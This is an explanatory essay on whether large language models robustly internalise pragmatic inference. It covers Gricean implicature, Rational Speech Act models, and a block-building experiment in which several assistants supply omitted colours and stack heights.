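# Zero-shot pragmatic competence in large language models and whether it is robustly internalised

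## How do listeners fill in what an instruction leaves unsaid?

Pragmatic competence is the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. People rely on it whenever they follow instructions, because speakers routinely leave out what they expect the listener to supply. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, study this with a block-building game. One instruction begins, "Stack three blue blocks in front of the existing blue blocks," and continues, "Then stack two blocks to the left of the tower you just built." The second sentence doesn't specify which of the game's five colours to use, but people build the second stack in blue.

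Listeners fill in missing details quite consistently. *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026) describes the version of the game for human players, in which 80 participants each followed 24 instructions that omitted either a colour or the height of a stack. They built something other than the expected structure on 13.75% of those trials. More than half of these departures were slips, such as a block in the wrong place, and participants guessed a different colour or height on only 5.89% of the trials. That rate is low given that half of the instructions came from a simulated writer whose omissions misled the builder two times out of three.

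Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now receive instructions like these constantly. Researchers disagree about how well the models infer what is left unsaid, and about whether their success reflects a stable, general ability or a collection of learned habits. Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the philosophy of language.

### What is said and what is meant

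The literal content of an utterance is what its words mean without help from the situation. In the second half of the blue-block instruction, the literal content is two blocks, one on top of the other, to the left of the tower. A red pair would satisfy it as well as a blue one. "Blue" is a contextual inference, a conclusion about the speaker's meaning that the listener draws from the situation. Listeners can infer numbers in the same way. Another instruction in the game calls for three green blocks and then "a yellow stack" beside them. The rules define a stack as more than one block and the grid is five blocks high, so any height from two to five fits the words. The expected answer is three, to match the green stack.

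The standard account of how speakers convey more than they say comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he imagines a motorist who tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. The passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. She has said only that a garage is nearby, but she has conveyed that it is, or may be, open and selling petrol. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature.

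Grice explained how listeners do this by supposing that talk is cooperative. Participants expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point, which he called the Cooperative Principle. Under it he listed more specific maxims: give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly. Grice thought the same expectations apply outside language. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car, for example, expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. He also admitted that he had framed the maxims as if talk were only for exchanging information, and that the scheme needed widening to cover directing what other people do, which includes giving instructions.

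Mayn traces the builder's inference to the maxim about giving enough information. On Grice's pattern, the builder reasons roughly as follows. The speaker has asked for two blocks without naming a colour. The builder has to match a particular structure, so the colour matters, and a cooperative speaker would not withhold it. The omission makes sense only if the speaker thinks the builder can already tell. Blue is the only colour anyone has mentioned. The speaker can expect the builder to notice this and has done nothing to stop the builder from inferring blue, so the speaker means blue. The conclusion also depends on the goal. If the two were decorating a shelf, silence about colour might well mean that any colour will do.

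Grice allowed that a hearer may grasp an implicature intuitively, without going through these steps one by one, provided that an argument could replace the intuition. This matters for interpreting experiments, because a builder who thinks about the speaker's intentions will put down the same two blue blocks as a builder with a fixed habit of repeating the last colour.

The theory has well-known problems, many of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry. One is that its reasoning also predicts implications that speakers rarely intend. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, and the Gricean explanation is that a speaker who believed all athletes smoke would have said so. But "several athletes smoke" is also a stronger claim than "some athletes smoke", and hardly anyone who says "some" means to deny that several do. The derivation looks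 convincing partly because we already know what "some" usually conveys. Another problem is that people imply things even when they are not cooperating, like a defendant who answers a question about a bank robbery by saying that he took his mother to the hospital that day.

The second objection matters little in the block game, where speaker and builder want the same structure. The first is more serious, because the Cooperative Principle doesn't explain why the last colour should be preferred to, say, a pattern of alternating colours. Part of the explanation may be convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a rival view, that speakers learn the common ways of implying things from other speakers, much as they learn vocabulary and grammar.

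"Blue" is not strictly an implicature in Grice's sense. He defined the term for cases where someone means one thing by saying that something else is the case, and a person giving a command does not say that anything is the case. Theorists also disagree about how to classify details that a listener fills in. If a speaker says that Alice ran to the edge of the cliff and jumped, the hearer understands that she jumped off the cliff. The linguist Robyn Carston counts "off the cliff" as part of what the speaker explicitly communicates, the philosopher Kent Bach puts such completions in their own category, and Wayne Davis treats them as ordinary implicatures. The missing colour looks a lot like the missing "off the cliff", so "contextual inference" is the safer term for it. Supplying the right colour does not show that a model would understand the remark about the garage.

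### Taking an inference back

Contextual inferences, unlike literal content, are cancelable, meaning that a speaker can withdraw them without contradicting anything already said. Suppose the instructor writes, "Now stack two blocks to the left of the tower," the builder reaches for two blue ones, and the instructor adds, "Use red for those." The builder drops a reasonable inference about color, but nothing in the first message was false, and the number and position still stand. Adding "Make it three" would have changed the instruction itself, and the builder could fairly complain that the instructor had first asked for two.

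Bila and colleagues point to a real exchange like this in a collection of dialogues from the building game Minecraft. An "architect" tells a builder to add another block to a finished row without naming its colour, and the builder chooses the colour of the most recently used block. In the next turn, the architect gives more information that cancels that choice.

Further words can cancel an implicature, and so can the situation alone. In a stock example, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work, which implicates that she is not going. If she adds that she might be able to leave early, she cancels the implicature, but it is still true that she has to work. If Alan had instead asked what she was doing that day, the same reply would have implicated nothing about the party. Similarly, in the block game, the listener would no longer infer blue if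 both players could see that the blue blocks had run out.

Cancelability is a useful sign of a contextual inference but not proof of one, because a speaker can also add a clause that rules out one reading of an ambiguous sentence. When a speaker cancels an inference, the listener can give up "blue" while keeping "two" only if they have kept track of which came from the words and which from the situation, or can at least go back to the words and work it out again.

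### Missing information and double meanings

The instruction "Put the red block on the blue block in the corner" is ambiguous because its words have more than one reading. It could mean that the blue block is in the corner and the red one should go on top of it, or that the red block is now on a blue one and should be moved to the corner. "Stack two blocks" is underspecified because it has one reading that leaves out details, such as which blocks to use.

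*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification for agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. It treats ambiguity as a property of language, and underspecification as a relation between a request and its context. A request is underspecified when its wording and the available context together don't settle which actions the user wants. The same request can therefore be underspecified in one setting and complete in another.

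*Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cook who asks a helper to pass the knife when there is a butter knife, a bread knife and a steak knife. A loaf on the board lets the helper infer that the cook wants the bread knife. Fried and colleagues list the case under ambiguity, but the difficulty is really that the cook hasn't said which knife, not that the word is unclear. The helper can work out which one from common ground, the information that both people share, including their goals, their general knowledge and the conversation so far. For the second blue stack, the useful common ground is the previous sentence and the blocks already on the grid.

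The literature uses "underspecified" in two ways. Bila and colleagues apply it to any instruction whose words omit the colour or number, even where the context makes the answer obvious. Under She and colleagues' definition, the blue-block instruction is no longer underspecified once the context settles the colour. The broader definition is more useful for studying how listeners fill gaps, because it leaves open whether the context supplies the missing information, and with some speakers it does not.

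### How a language model comes to follow instructions

A language model's training has two broad stages, and either could teach it to fill gaps. In the first stage, developers train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of such predictions, the network is a base model, which is good at continuing text. Given the blue-block instruction, it might produce the positions of two blue blocks, or it might produce a third instruction, because building instructions often come in lists.

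Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it on requests paired with good responses, so it learns to answer a request instead of continuing the text. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the preferred kind. Many developers also reward the model for getting checkable tasks right, such as mathematics problems or computer programs.

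Ordinary text often shows people leaving things out and others responding sensibly, so a base model could plausibly learn to fill in what is missing from prediction alone. Bila and colleagues point out that models learn from language whose meaning routinely goes beyond its literal content. Post-training could also teach this skill, since people who rate answers presumably dislike an assistant that asks about the obvious or guesses badly.

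A test is zero-shot when the prompt contains no worked examples of the task. The model reads the rules of the grid, receives an instruction that doesn't mention colour, and has to build the structure. If the prompt began with several such instructions and their correct structures, the model could copy the pattern, which machine-learning researchers call in-context learning. A model can also learn from feedback during a conversation. Once it is told whether a structure was right, it may treat the speaker's next instruction differently. Bila and colleagues call this in-context adaptation. Neither process changes the model's weights, but in a long session with feedback after every structure, only the earliest answers are strictly zero-shot.

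"Zero-shot" describes the prompt, not the model's training data. Bila and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained directly on building-game dialogues reproduce the same-colour inference, so models can learn the pattern from text of that kind. A large commercial model may have been trained on a lot of similar material.

"Pretrained" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it refers to the base model alone, but it is also used loosely for any model that a researcher tests without further training, and most of those models have had post-training. OpenAI's finished assistants, for example, still carry the name GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". The three models in the main block-building experiments, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are all finished assistants too. If one of them stacks blue blocks when first asked, learning to predict text may have been enough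 to produce the inference, or post-training may have added it or made an existing tendency reliable. The assistant's behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers have to compare a base model with its own post-trained version.

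## What would show that a model has internalised the ability?

A model that responds to "Then stack two blocks" by stacking two blue ones may be applying a learned default, such as always repeating the last colour. It can do that by keeping track of colours alone, without considering the person giving the instruction.

The model may instead reason about why the speaker chose these words. In that case it represents, in some form, what the speaker wants and what they expect the builder to know, and it chooses blue because blue best explains the omission.

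An intermediate possibility is that a model has learned a shortcut. Working out a speaker's reasons is slow, and someone who has done it often may come to recognise the answer without repeating the work. A language model could pick up this habit from text, because the people who wrote the text were reasoning about one another. Machine-learning researchers call the general technique amortised inference, in which a system does the slow computation during training so that it can later produce the result in one quick step.

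A habit distilled from reasoning should be more flexible than a plain default such as "repeat the last colour". For example, a model with the distilled habit should stop choosing blue when the blue blocks have run out, as it would if it reasoned explicitly, while the default has no such exception. The distinction is not sharp, though, because a default with enough exceptions starts to look like distilled reasoning.

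### Defaults and shortcuts in people

Linguists have had a similar argument about people. Stephen Levinson held that many implicatures arise by default from three rules of thumb, which Mayn summarises. First, what a speaker doesn't mention is not the case, so "some" suggests "not all". Second, an ordinary description stands for an ordinary situation. Third, an unusual description signals an unusual situation, so "she caused the car to stop" suggests that she didn't simply brake. Context can override all three. The block inference resembles the second rule, if carrying on in the same colour is the ordinary thing to do. This is only an analogy, because Levinson meant his defaults for expressions like "some", which imply much the same thing from one conversation to the next.

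In Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, listeners go beyond the literal meaning when the result is relevant enough to justify the effort. Unlike a default interpretation, this allows for differences between speakers and situations.

The experiments don't consistently favour one theory. According to Mayn, people take extra time to get from "some" to "not all", and they give more literal answers when another task is occupying them, which is hard to explain if they make the inference by default. But people can reach the figurative meaning of familiar metaphors very quickly. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* suggests a possible explanation, that people may need logical reasoning in new settings but have amortised it for conventional expressions.

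People also use shortcuts that have nothing to do with the speaker. In *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, Mayn and Demberg (2023) asked players of a picture-matching game to explain their choices, and found that quirks of the pictures had inflated the scores. Some players picked the right creature because its hat pointed the same way as the hat in the message. Mayn reports that 27.5% of correct answers on the easier type of item came with explanations that showed neither sound reasoning nor guessing, and most of those were about visual resemblance. Such explanations almost disappeared when the experimenters switched to plain shapes and colours.

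### Reasoning about the speaker, in formulas

The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns Grice's account into arithmetic. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build it up in three layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, who hears a message u and considers every picture r that it fits:

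L₀(r | u) ∝ P(r) · ⟦u⟧(r)

P(r) is the probability, before any message arrives, that the speaker would refer to picture r. ⟦u⟧(r) is 1 if message u is true of the picture and 0 if false. The sign ∝ means the listener rescales the results to add up to 1.

Next comes a pragmatic speaker, who chooses messages by imagining their effect on the literal listener:

S₁(u | r) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(r | u) − C(u)])

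C(u) is the cost of a message, such as its length. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker favours the best message. When α is zero, the speaker picks a true message at random. The model reflects several of Grice's maxims, since the speaker avoids falsehoods and prefers messages that are informative and brief.

At the top, a pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's behaviour:

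L₁(r | u) ∝ P(r) · S₁(u | r)

Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, use a game that illustrates the layers. The pictures are a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle. Both players know the speaker can send only "red", "green", "triangle" or "circle". The speaker sends "red". Suppose all pictures are equally likely beforehand and sending any message takes no effort.

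A literal listener who hears "red" gives the two red pictures a probability of 1/2 each. A second listener thinks the speaker picks a true message at random. For the red square, "red" is the only true message available, so the speaker always sends it. For the red triangle, the speaker sends "red" half the time and "triangle" the other half. "Red" is therefore twice as likely to come from a speaker who means the square, so the second listener gives the square a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

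A listener who assumes a pragmatic speaker favours the square on hearing "red". To a literal listener, "triangle" identifies the red triangle, while "red" has an even chance of doing so. With α at 1, the speaker therefore sends "triangle" twice as often as "red" for that picture, so "red" has a probability of 1/3. The pragmatic listener then gives the square a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. For any α, this probability is (1 + 2^α) / (2 + 2^α), which is 9/10 when α is 3 and approaches 1 as α grows.

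A listener who assumes a random speaker already has most of the preference for the square. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, point out that success in this game therefore doesn't show that a player was thinking about a cooperative speaker. A harder version tests this better. It replaces the red square with a red circle, so that both red pictures have a second message. On hearing "red", a listener who assumes a random speaker gives each red picture a probability of 1/2. A listener who assumes a pragmatic speaker notices that "triangle" would have been unambiguous, while "circle" would also fit the blue circle. With α at 1, this listener gives the red circle a probability of 3/5.

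People find the harder version difficult. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, the study that Duff and colleagues build on, 51 players chose the target on 77% of the easier items and 57% of the harder ones. Under the best-fitting model, roughly 30% of players were literal listeners, 56% reasoned about a random speaker and only 14% reasoned about a pragmatic one. Duff and colleagues suggest that people have the deeper ability but stick to low-effort strategies until experience gives them a reason to try harder.

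The block game works differently, because naming any of the five colours carries the same penalty. If all five start out equally likely, then under the formulas a listener who hears "two blocks" gives each colour a probability of 1/5, so the omission alone doesn't favour blue. Suppose instead that both players expect blue with a probability of 60% and each other colour with 10%. Let α be 1, and let the penalty for naming a colour be log 2, which halves the weight of the longer message in the speaker's choice. A speaker who wants blue then leaves the colour out about 55% of the time, and one who wants red only about 17% of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears no colour therefore raises the probability of blue from 60% to 83%.

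Reasoning about the speaker strengthened an expectation that had to come from somewhere else, such as experience of how people build things. So even a builder who reasons carefully may start from something like a default, and two blue blocks are weak evidence of how the builder reasoned from there.

A close fit to the formulas doesn't show that a model has internalised the ability either. Frank and Goodman's original predictions matched people's answers almost perfectly, but *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) found that a literal listener model did just as well if it also took account of which picture a speaker was most likely to mean. The formulas specify what a rational listener would conclude, and a fast habit could produce the same conclusions.

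In some engineered systems the layers are separate components, so a researcher can switch one off. *Colors in Context* (2017) contrasts the "reflex" interpretations of a trained network with the "reasoned" ones of a pragmatic model built on top of it, and suggests that people fall somewhere between. Large language models are not designed with this division, but they do seem to have some of the abilities that pragmatic reasoning needs. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, used language models inside a hand-written reasoning procedure. The models were good at proposing things a speaker might have said or meant. When evaluating these alternatives, they were better at intuitive judgements than at theoretical or formal ones.

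### Competence and performance

Chomsky distinguished in 1965 between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in practice. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Psychologists watch for both problems in people, but researchers who study language models worry almost entirely about models that pass a test without the competence it is meant to measure.

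A model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that can't answer in the required format, but whose probabilities for the alternative completions may still show the competence. Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the people get instructions and practice rounds and the model gets neither.

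It is less clear what "competence" means for a model. The word may imply knowledge in a sense that applies only to humans. There is a separate dispute over whether linguists can learn anything about human competence from language models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) fairly readily treats them as models of human performance, since they learn from text that people produced, but finds that treating them as models of competence depends on controversial theoretical assumptions.

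Researchers who apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models disagree about what counts as evidence of competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to strings of words, and its performance in how it responds to prompts. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) looks for competence in the model's internal activity and places string probabilities closer to performance. Either measure can overstate competence, since a string can be probable because its wording is common, and a network can contain information that it never uses.

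*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) offers a more useful idea, although it concerns relationships between word meanings rather than pragmatics. If a system is competent at a task, its behaviour is caused by the properties that matter to the task and not by others. A competent model's response to the blue-block instruction should therefore depend on the speaker's goal and what both players can see, but not on the format in which the builder reports coordinates.

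### Six tests

Researchers have no generally accepted framework for studying competence in language models, so any definition of "robustly internalised" is partly a choice. A demanding definition would require a model to draw a pragmatic inference on first encounter, across many kinds of case and despite irrelevant changes to the test. The model would also have to withdraw the inference when it doesn't hold, act on it when it does, and derive it from an internal representation of the relevant facts.

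| Test | Learned default | Reasoning about the speaker | Distilled habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First encounter | Succeeds if training covered the pattern | Succeeds in unfamiliar games too | Succeeds in familiar kinds of situation |
| Breadth | Patchy, with a separate habit for each kind of case | Broad, wherever the model knows enough about the world | Broad for common cases, weaker for new ones |
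| Stability | Breaks when a change removes the habit's cue | Survives changes that don't matter to the speaker's meaning | Survives familiar variations |
| Withdrawal | Yields to an explicit correction, then returns | Weakens for the unreliable speaker only | Partial, or slow to change |
| Use in action | Acts on the usual reading and has no reason to ask | Asks when a wrong guess would cost more than a question | Acts well in familiar settings, may ask out of habit |
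| Causal role | Recent colours drive the answer | The speaker's goals and knowledge drive it | Either, depending on what the habit preserved |

A model could succeed at a game on first encounter because its training data contained similar dialogues, so an unfamiliar game is more informative than a familiar one. Failure is also ambiguous because the model may have misunderstood the grid, so the test needs a comparison condition with fully specified instructions. People also do poorly on the harder picture game in short studies, and we don't usually conclude that they lack pragmatic competence.

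Breadth is hard to judge because a model that succeeds on many kinds of example may have learned a separate habit for each. Failures are also hard to interpret. A model that doesn't know that garages sell petrol will miss the point of Grice's example however well it reasons about speakers. Some cases also require additional kinds of reasoning. The basic Rational Speech Act model gives zero probability to any reading that the literal meaning rules out, so it can't interpret "lovely weather" as a complaint about the rain. *$(RSA)^2$* (2025) solves this by having the listener also reason about the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as irony. A language model could therefore fail on irony and still reason well about omitted colours.

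To test stability, the experimenter changes the colour names, the prompt layout or the way of reading off the answer, and keeps the speaker's situation the same. If the inference disappears, the original success probably depended on some surface detail, though the new format may simply be harder to answer in. If the inference survives, the model could still be following a default such as "repeat the last colour", which works equally well with purple or blue blocks. It therefore helps to also change something that does matter, such as which blocks both players can see, and check that the answer changes.

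The withdrawal test relies on cancelability. An explicit "use red" is too easy a test, since even Levinson's default inferences give way to context. A better test uses a speaker whose omissions repeatedly mislead. The model should then infer less from what that speaker leaves out, while still believing what the speaker says and without changing how it interprets other speakers. Mayn and colleagues model this with a listener who assigns probability λ to the speaker being perfectly pragmatic and 1 − λ to the speaker choosing true messages at random. In the easier picture game, the listener then assigns the target a probability of 2 / (3 − λ), which is 1 at λ = 1, 4/5 at λ = 1/2 and 2/3 at λ = 0.

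A model that keeps choosing the target hasn't necessarily failed to adapt, because the target remains the best guess throughout. The same is true in the block game. If a speaker who omits the colour means the last one only a third of the time, and the other four colours are equally likely, each of those has a probability of 1/6, so the last colour is still the best guess. The model's confidence and requests for clarification are therefore better evidence of adaptation than the structure it builds. People adjust to the speaker, and are more likely to take an ambiguous message literally if they think a four-year-old sent it. A model that adjusts may understand something about the speaker, or it may only have learned to associate one name in the conversation with errors.

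Bila and colleagues argue for testing how models act on language, because questions about meaning test pragmatic knowledge in isolation. A model might explain that "two blocks" means two blue blocks and then build something else. That wouldn't prove that the explanation reflected no understanding, since people's answers and behaviour can also differ. In experiments that Mayn reports, people rated ChatGPT's pragmatic abilities very highly when asked, yet drew fewer inferences from its messages than from another adult's. A model may also fail to ask a sensible question because its training discouraged questions, or because it misjudges whether asking is worthwhile. Correct action is compatible with all three accounts whenever the usual reading is right.

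To test whether a model's internal activity plays a causal role, researchers alter it and see whether the model's interpretation changes. Finding the intended colour in that activity isn't enough, since the model might not use the information. But a causal effect could also come from a learned default. If changing the representation of the last colour switches the model's interpretation from blue blocks to red ones, the result fits a simple repetition habit as well as it fits reasoning. Stronger evidence would be that the inference disappears when researchers change what the model represents about the speaker's knowledge and leave the colours alone. If the inference remains, they may have altered the wrong part of the network, or the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

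## Do models supply a missing colour or number without being shown how?

In the first experiment by Bila and colleagues, three commercial assistants supplied the expected colour or number about nine times out of ten or more when the speaker was cooperative. The researchers take this main result as confirmation of zero-shot pragmatic competence. It supports that conclusion only partly, because most of the answers came after feedback on similar instructions and a one-line rule would have scored higher than any of the models.

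### The game in text form

Human players build the structures on a screen, but Bila and colleagues turned the game into text for the models. The prompt describes a grid of nine by nine squares with the origin in the middle. A block's x coordinate runs from left to right and its z coordinate from back to front, both from −400 to 400 in steps of 100. Its y coordinate gives the height, which is 50 on the ground and increases by 100 with each level. The model answers with the colour and coordinates of every block on the grid, including any that were there at the start. It then rates its certainty that the structure is right from 1 to 4.

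Suppose the grid starts with a row of three blue blocks across the middle. The instruction is "Behind the rightmost blue block, build a red stack of three blocks," followed by a request for a yellow stack directly to the right of the red one. The red blocks go at x = 100 and z = −100, at heights 50, 150 and 250. The yellow stack goes at x = 200 and z = −100, but the instruction doesn't specify its height. The expected answer is three blocks. A stack of two yellow blocks would count as wrong even though it fits the instruction. Three yellow blocks in the wrong place would also count as wrong.

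The prompt also keeps the cover story from the human version, which is that earlier participants wrote the instructions and the aim is to rebuild the structures they saw. The experimenters actually simulate both speakers. "Pragmatic Pia" omits a colour or height only when it is unchanged from the previous building step, while "Literal Lisa" also omits ones that have changed. The prompt gives the speakers' names but doesn't explain how they differ.

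Each session has 40 instructions, 20 from each speaker. Of each speaker's 20, eight are complete, six lack a colour and six lack a number. After every answer the model receives a verdict, the coordinates it sent and the correct coordinates, all of which stay in the conversation. Bila and colleagues ran 30 separate sessions with each model, varied the order of the items, and balanced which speaker came first. Each model therefore received 360 incomplete instructions from Pia.

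### Results with the cooperative speaker

All three models built the correct structure for more than 95% of the complete instructions, with an average certainty above 3.85 out of 4, so they could handle the grid and its coordinates. With Pia, GPT-5.1 built the expected structure in 98% of the underspecified cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.8%. That is roughly 7, 27 and 40 misses out of 360.

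Some of those misses probably had nothing to do with inference. Bila and colleagues sorted the unexpected structures into mistakes, such as misplaced blocks, and guesses at a different colour or height. The models may have made mistakes on up to 5% of complete instructions. If they made them as often on incomplete ones, mistakes could explain all of GPT-5.1's misses and nearly half of Gemini's. When the models guessed, Claude mostly varied the height, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini varied both height and colour. People also guess heights more often than colours. Mayn's explanation is that there are fewer heights to choose from, so a guess is more likely to be right.

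The results are good evidence that these models don't treat a missing colour as a free choice. Whether the results confirm "pragmatic competence" depends partly on how the term is defined. Bila and colleagues describe pragmatic reasoning in their task as filling gaps from context and stopping when those inferences prove unreliable. Pia's inferences never fail, so her half of the experiment tests only the first ability.

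The test conditions are also easy. Each incomplete instruction follows one or two sentences of context, the wording varies little, and there is usually one obvious colour or number to carry over. Bila and colleagues note that their materials leave out cues common in natural conversation, such as "another" and "one more".

### How many of the answers were zero-shot?

Each session opened with two practice trials. If the practice instructions were complete, they taught the model only the answer format, which is compatible with a zero-shot test. The prompt gave two small hints that something might be missing, though neither revealed the answer. It defined a stack as more than one block, which matters only when an instruction doesn't give the height, and it asked for a certainty rating every time.

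Feedback is a bigger problem. After the first instruction without a colour, the model sees the structure Pia meant, in which the new blocks match the previous ones in colour. By her last incomplete instruction, the conversation contains eleven others with their correct answers. Bila and colleagues distinguish this in-context adaptation from in-context learning, but when the speaker is Pia, the conversation becomes much like a prompt with worked examples.

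Strictly, then, only the first omission in a session is zero-shot, or at most the first missing colour and the first missing number. Bila and colleagues show how answers changed over time, but they divide each speaker's 20 instructions into four segments, so even the first segment mixes answers given before and after feedback.

The averages still allow a rough lower bound on how often GPT-5.1 was right on first encounters. Pia came first in about 15 of its 30 sessions, which gives about 30 first encounters with a missing colour or a missing number. GPT-5.1 missed only about seven of Pia's incomplete instructions, so even if every miss fell on a first encounter, it would have got at least 23 of the 30 right. If we count only the first omission in each of those sessions, the bound drops to about 8 out of 15, still well above the one in four or five expected from random guessing. The same calculation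 is almost uninformative for Claude and Gemini, because they missed enough instructions to cover nearly all their first encounters.

I would be surprised if the misses were concentrated there. Feedback can also lower a score. In the other half of the sessions, the models received Pia's instructions after 20 from Lisa, whose omissions had often misled them. Gemini never fully recovered from this, so its 88.8% may understate how readily it makes the inference at first sight. From the numbers, I think all three models usually make it at first sight, but the published averages show this only for GPT-5.1.

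Bila and colleagues picked these three models after a pilot, partly because they gave lower certainty ratings when an instruction left something out. They excluded Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Grok-4.1, which built about as accurately as the others but gave nearly everything the top certainty rating. They also excluded DeepSeek-R1, which did badly on complete instructions and didn't keep to the answer format.

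Selecting models this way most affects the results about confidence, because a model that never expressed doubt could not have been included. It affects the claim about filling gaps less, because Llama and Grok could build just as well. DeepSeek-R1's failure is uninformative, because a model that can't place blocks from a complete description may still know which colour the speaker meant. All three selected models had also been post-trained, which may have contributed to their success.

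### The same convention in earlier building games

People left out colours in building games well before this experiment. Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier (2019), in *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft*, collected 509 typed conversations from 40 volunteers. One player, the architect, could see a target structure and had to explain it to another, the builder, who had blocks in six colours. Architects often relied on what the builder had just done. Given the instruction "Two more in the same direction", the builder has to infer the colour and starting point from the last few blocks.

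A very small model can learn to use such cues. In *Aligning Predictive Uncertainty with Clarification Questions in Grounded Dialog*, Naszádi, Manggala and Monz (2023) trained ten copies of T5-small on these conversations and on data from IGLU, a series of competitions in which programs follow building instructions in a similar block world. Five copies had already learned from ordinary text, and five started from random weights. The networks relied on the colours of structures already on the grid when deciding which colour to place.

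Naszádi and colleagues also took instructions that human builders had found clear and deleted the colour or the number. On the best measure, deleting the colour raised the combined networks' uncertainty about colour in 95% of cases, and deleting the number raised their uncertainty about whether to continue after the first action in 88%. T5-small is tiny by current standards, and it seems unlikely that it inferred why an architect had left out the colour. Fitting patterns in dialogue can be enough for a model to carry over a colour, or to be less certain about an unstated one.

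The convention has limits, though, and human builders often asked about missing colours and numbers, which Naszádi and colleagues describe as a dominant source of communication errors in these games. *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* (2023) gives examples from the IGLU data. Someone asked "Which color blocks?" in response to "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally", and someone asked how many yellow blocks should go "across the north". In a Minecraft conversation in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), the architect wanted two blocks on either side of "the yellow block touching the orange", and the builder asked about the colour.

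These cases differ from Pia's instructions, which helps to explain the questions. The first two don't describe an earlier building step whose colour or number the builder could reuse. The builder could have copied the colour of the highest block, but the architect mentioned that block only to say where the new ones should go. The third mentions two colours, and the builder could have reused either.

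Some builders started moving blocks before it was clear what to build, according to *BAP v2* (2025), which revises the tests that researchers base on the Minecraft conversations. In its example, an architect asks for a rectangle "to the right of that" without giving a size or colour. *BAP v2* treats such cases as unsuitable for evaluation. Human responses therefore range from silently carrying over a colour, to guessing, to asking, and Pia's instructions come from the easiest part of that range.

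The Minecraft conversations have been available since 2019, so the developers of GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini could have included them in training, though there is no direct evidence that they did. The models couldn't have answered by reproducing those conversations word for word, since the experiment uses its own instructions and coordinate format. But they would only need the convention, which is also common outside games. For example, someone who says "Paint the door green, then do the window frames" probably wants green window frames.

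This weakens the experiment as a test of first encounter, for which a game with less common conventions would be better.

### Would a simple rule do as well?

Bila and colleagues define the inference as assuming that a structure has the same colour and size as the one built just before it, unless the instruction says otherwise. Pia always follows this rule, so a program that could parse the sentences and place the blocks would score 100% by taking any unstated colour or size from the previous step.

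The table compares the three models with some simple strategies. The strategies' figures are calculations that assume perfect block placement. The figure for always building three high is an estimate, because it uses the share of threes from a benchmark that includes both speakers.

| Builder | Expected structure on Pia's incomplete instructions |
|---|---|
| Random choice among five colours and four heights | about 23% |
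| Copies the last colour, always builds three high | about 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98% |
| Copies the last colour and the last height | 100% |

The models scored higher than they could have by always building three high, so they were almost certainly using the height of the earlier structure at least some of the time. The scores don't show whether the models were following a learned default or reasoning about the speaker.

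The estimate for always building three high comes from *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (Whitten, Chen and Baddam, 2026), which describes a system for the interactive version of the game, where the builder may also ask a question. Across both speakers, three was the right answer in 53% of trials with a missing number, and copying the height of a neighbouring stack, or otherwise defaulting to three, was right in about 65%.

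The 65% is lower than the models' scores with Pia, but it also covers Lisa's instructions, some of which have answers that nobody could infer. According to Mayn, the contextual reading is right on all six of Pia's missing numbers and on only two of Lisa's six, which makes 8 out of 12, or about 67%. A builder who always drew the inference that the experiment tests would therefore do about as well as the simple rule. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that the benchmark mixes the two speakers' trials in the same proportions as the human experiment, and because a neighbouring stack isn't always the one built last.

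The system's overall accuracy supports the same conclusion. In a session of 40 instructions, a builder who never asked questions, always took the contextual reading and made no mistakes would get 32 right (80%): all 16 complete instructions, all 12 of Pia's incomplete ones and 4 of Lisa's. When Whitten and colleagues stopped their system from asking questions, its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 76.7%. This comparison is also rough, but it suggests that ordinary guesses come close to the best that the contextual reading can achieve on this benchmark.

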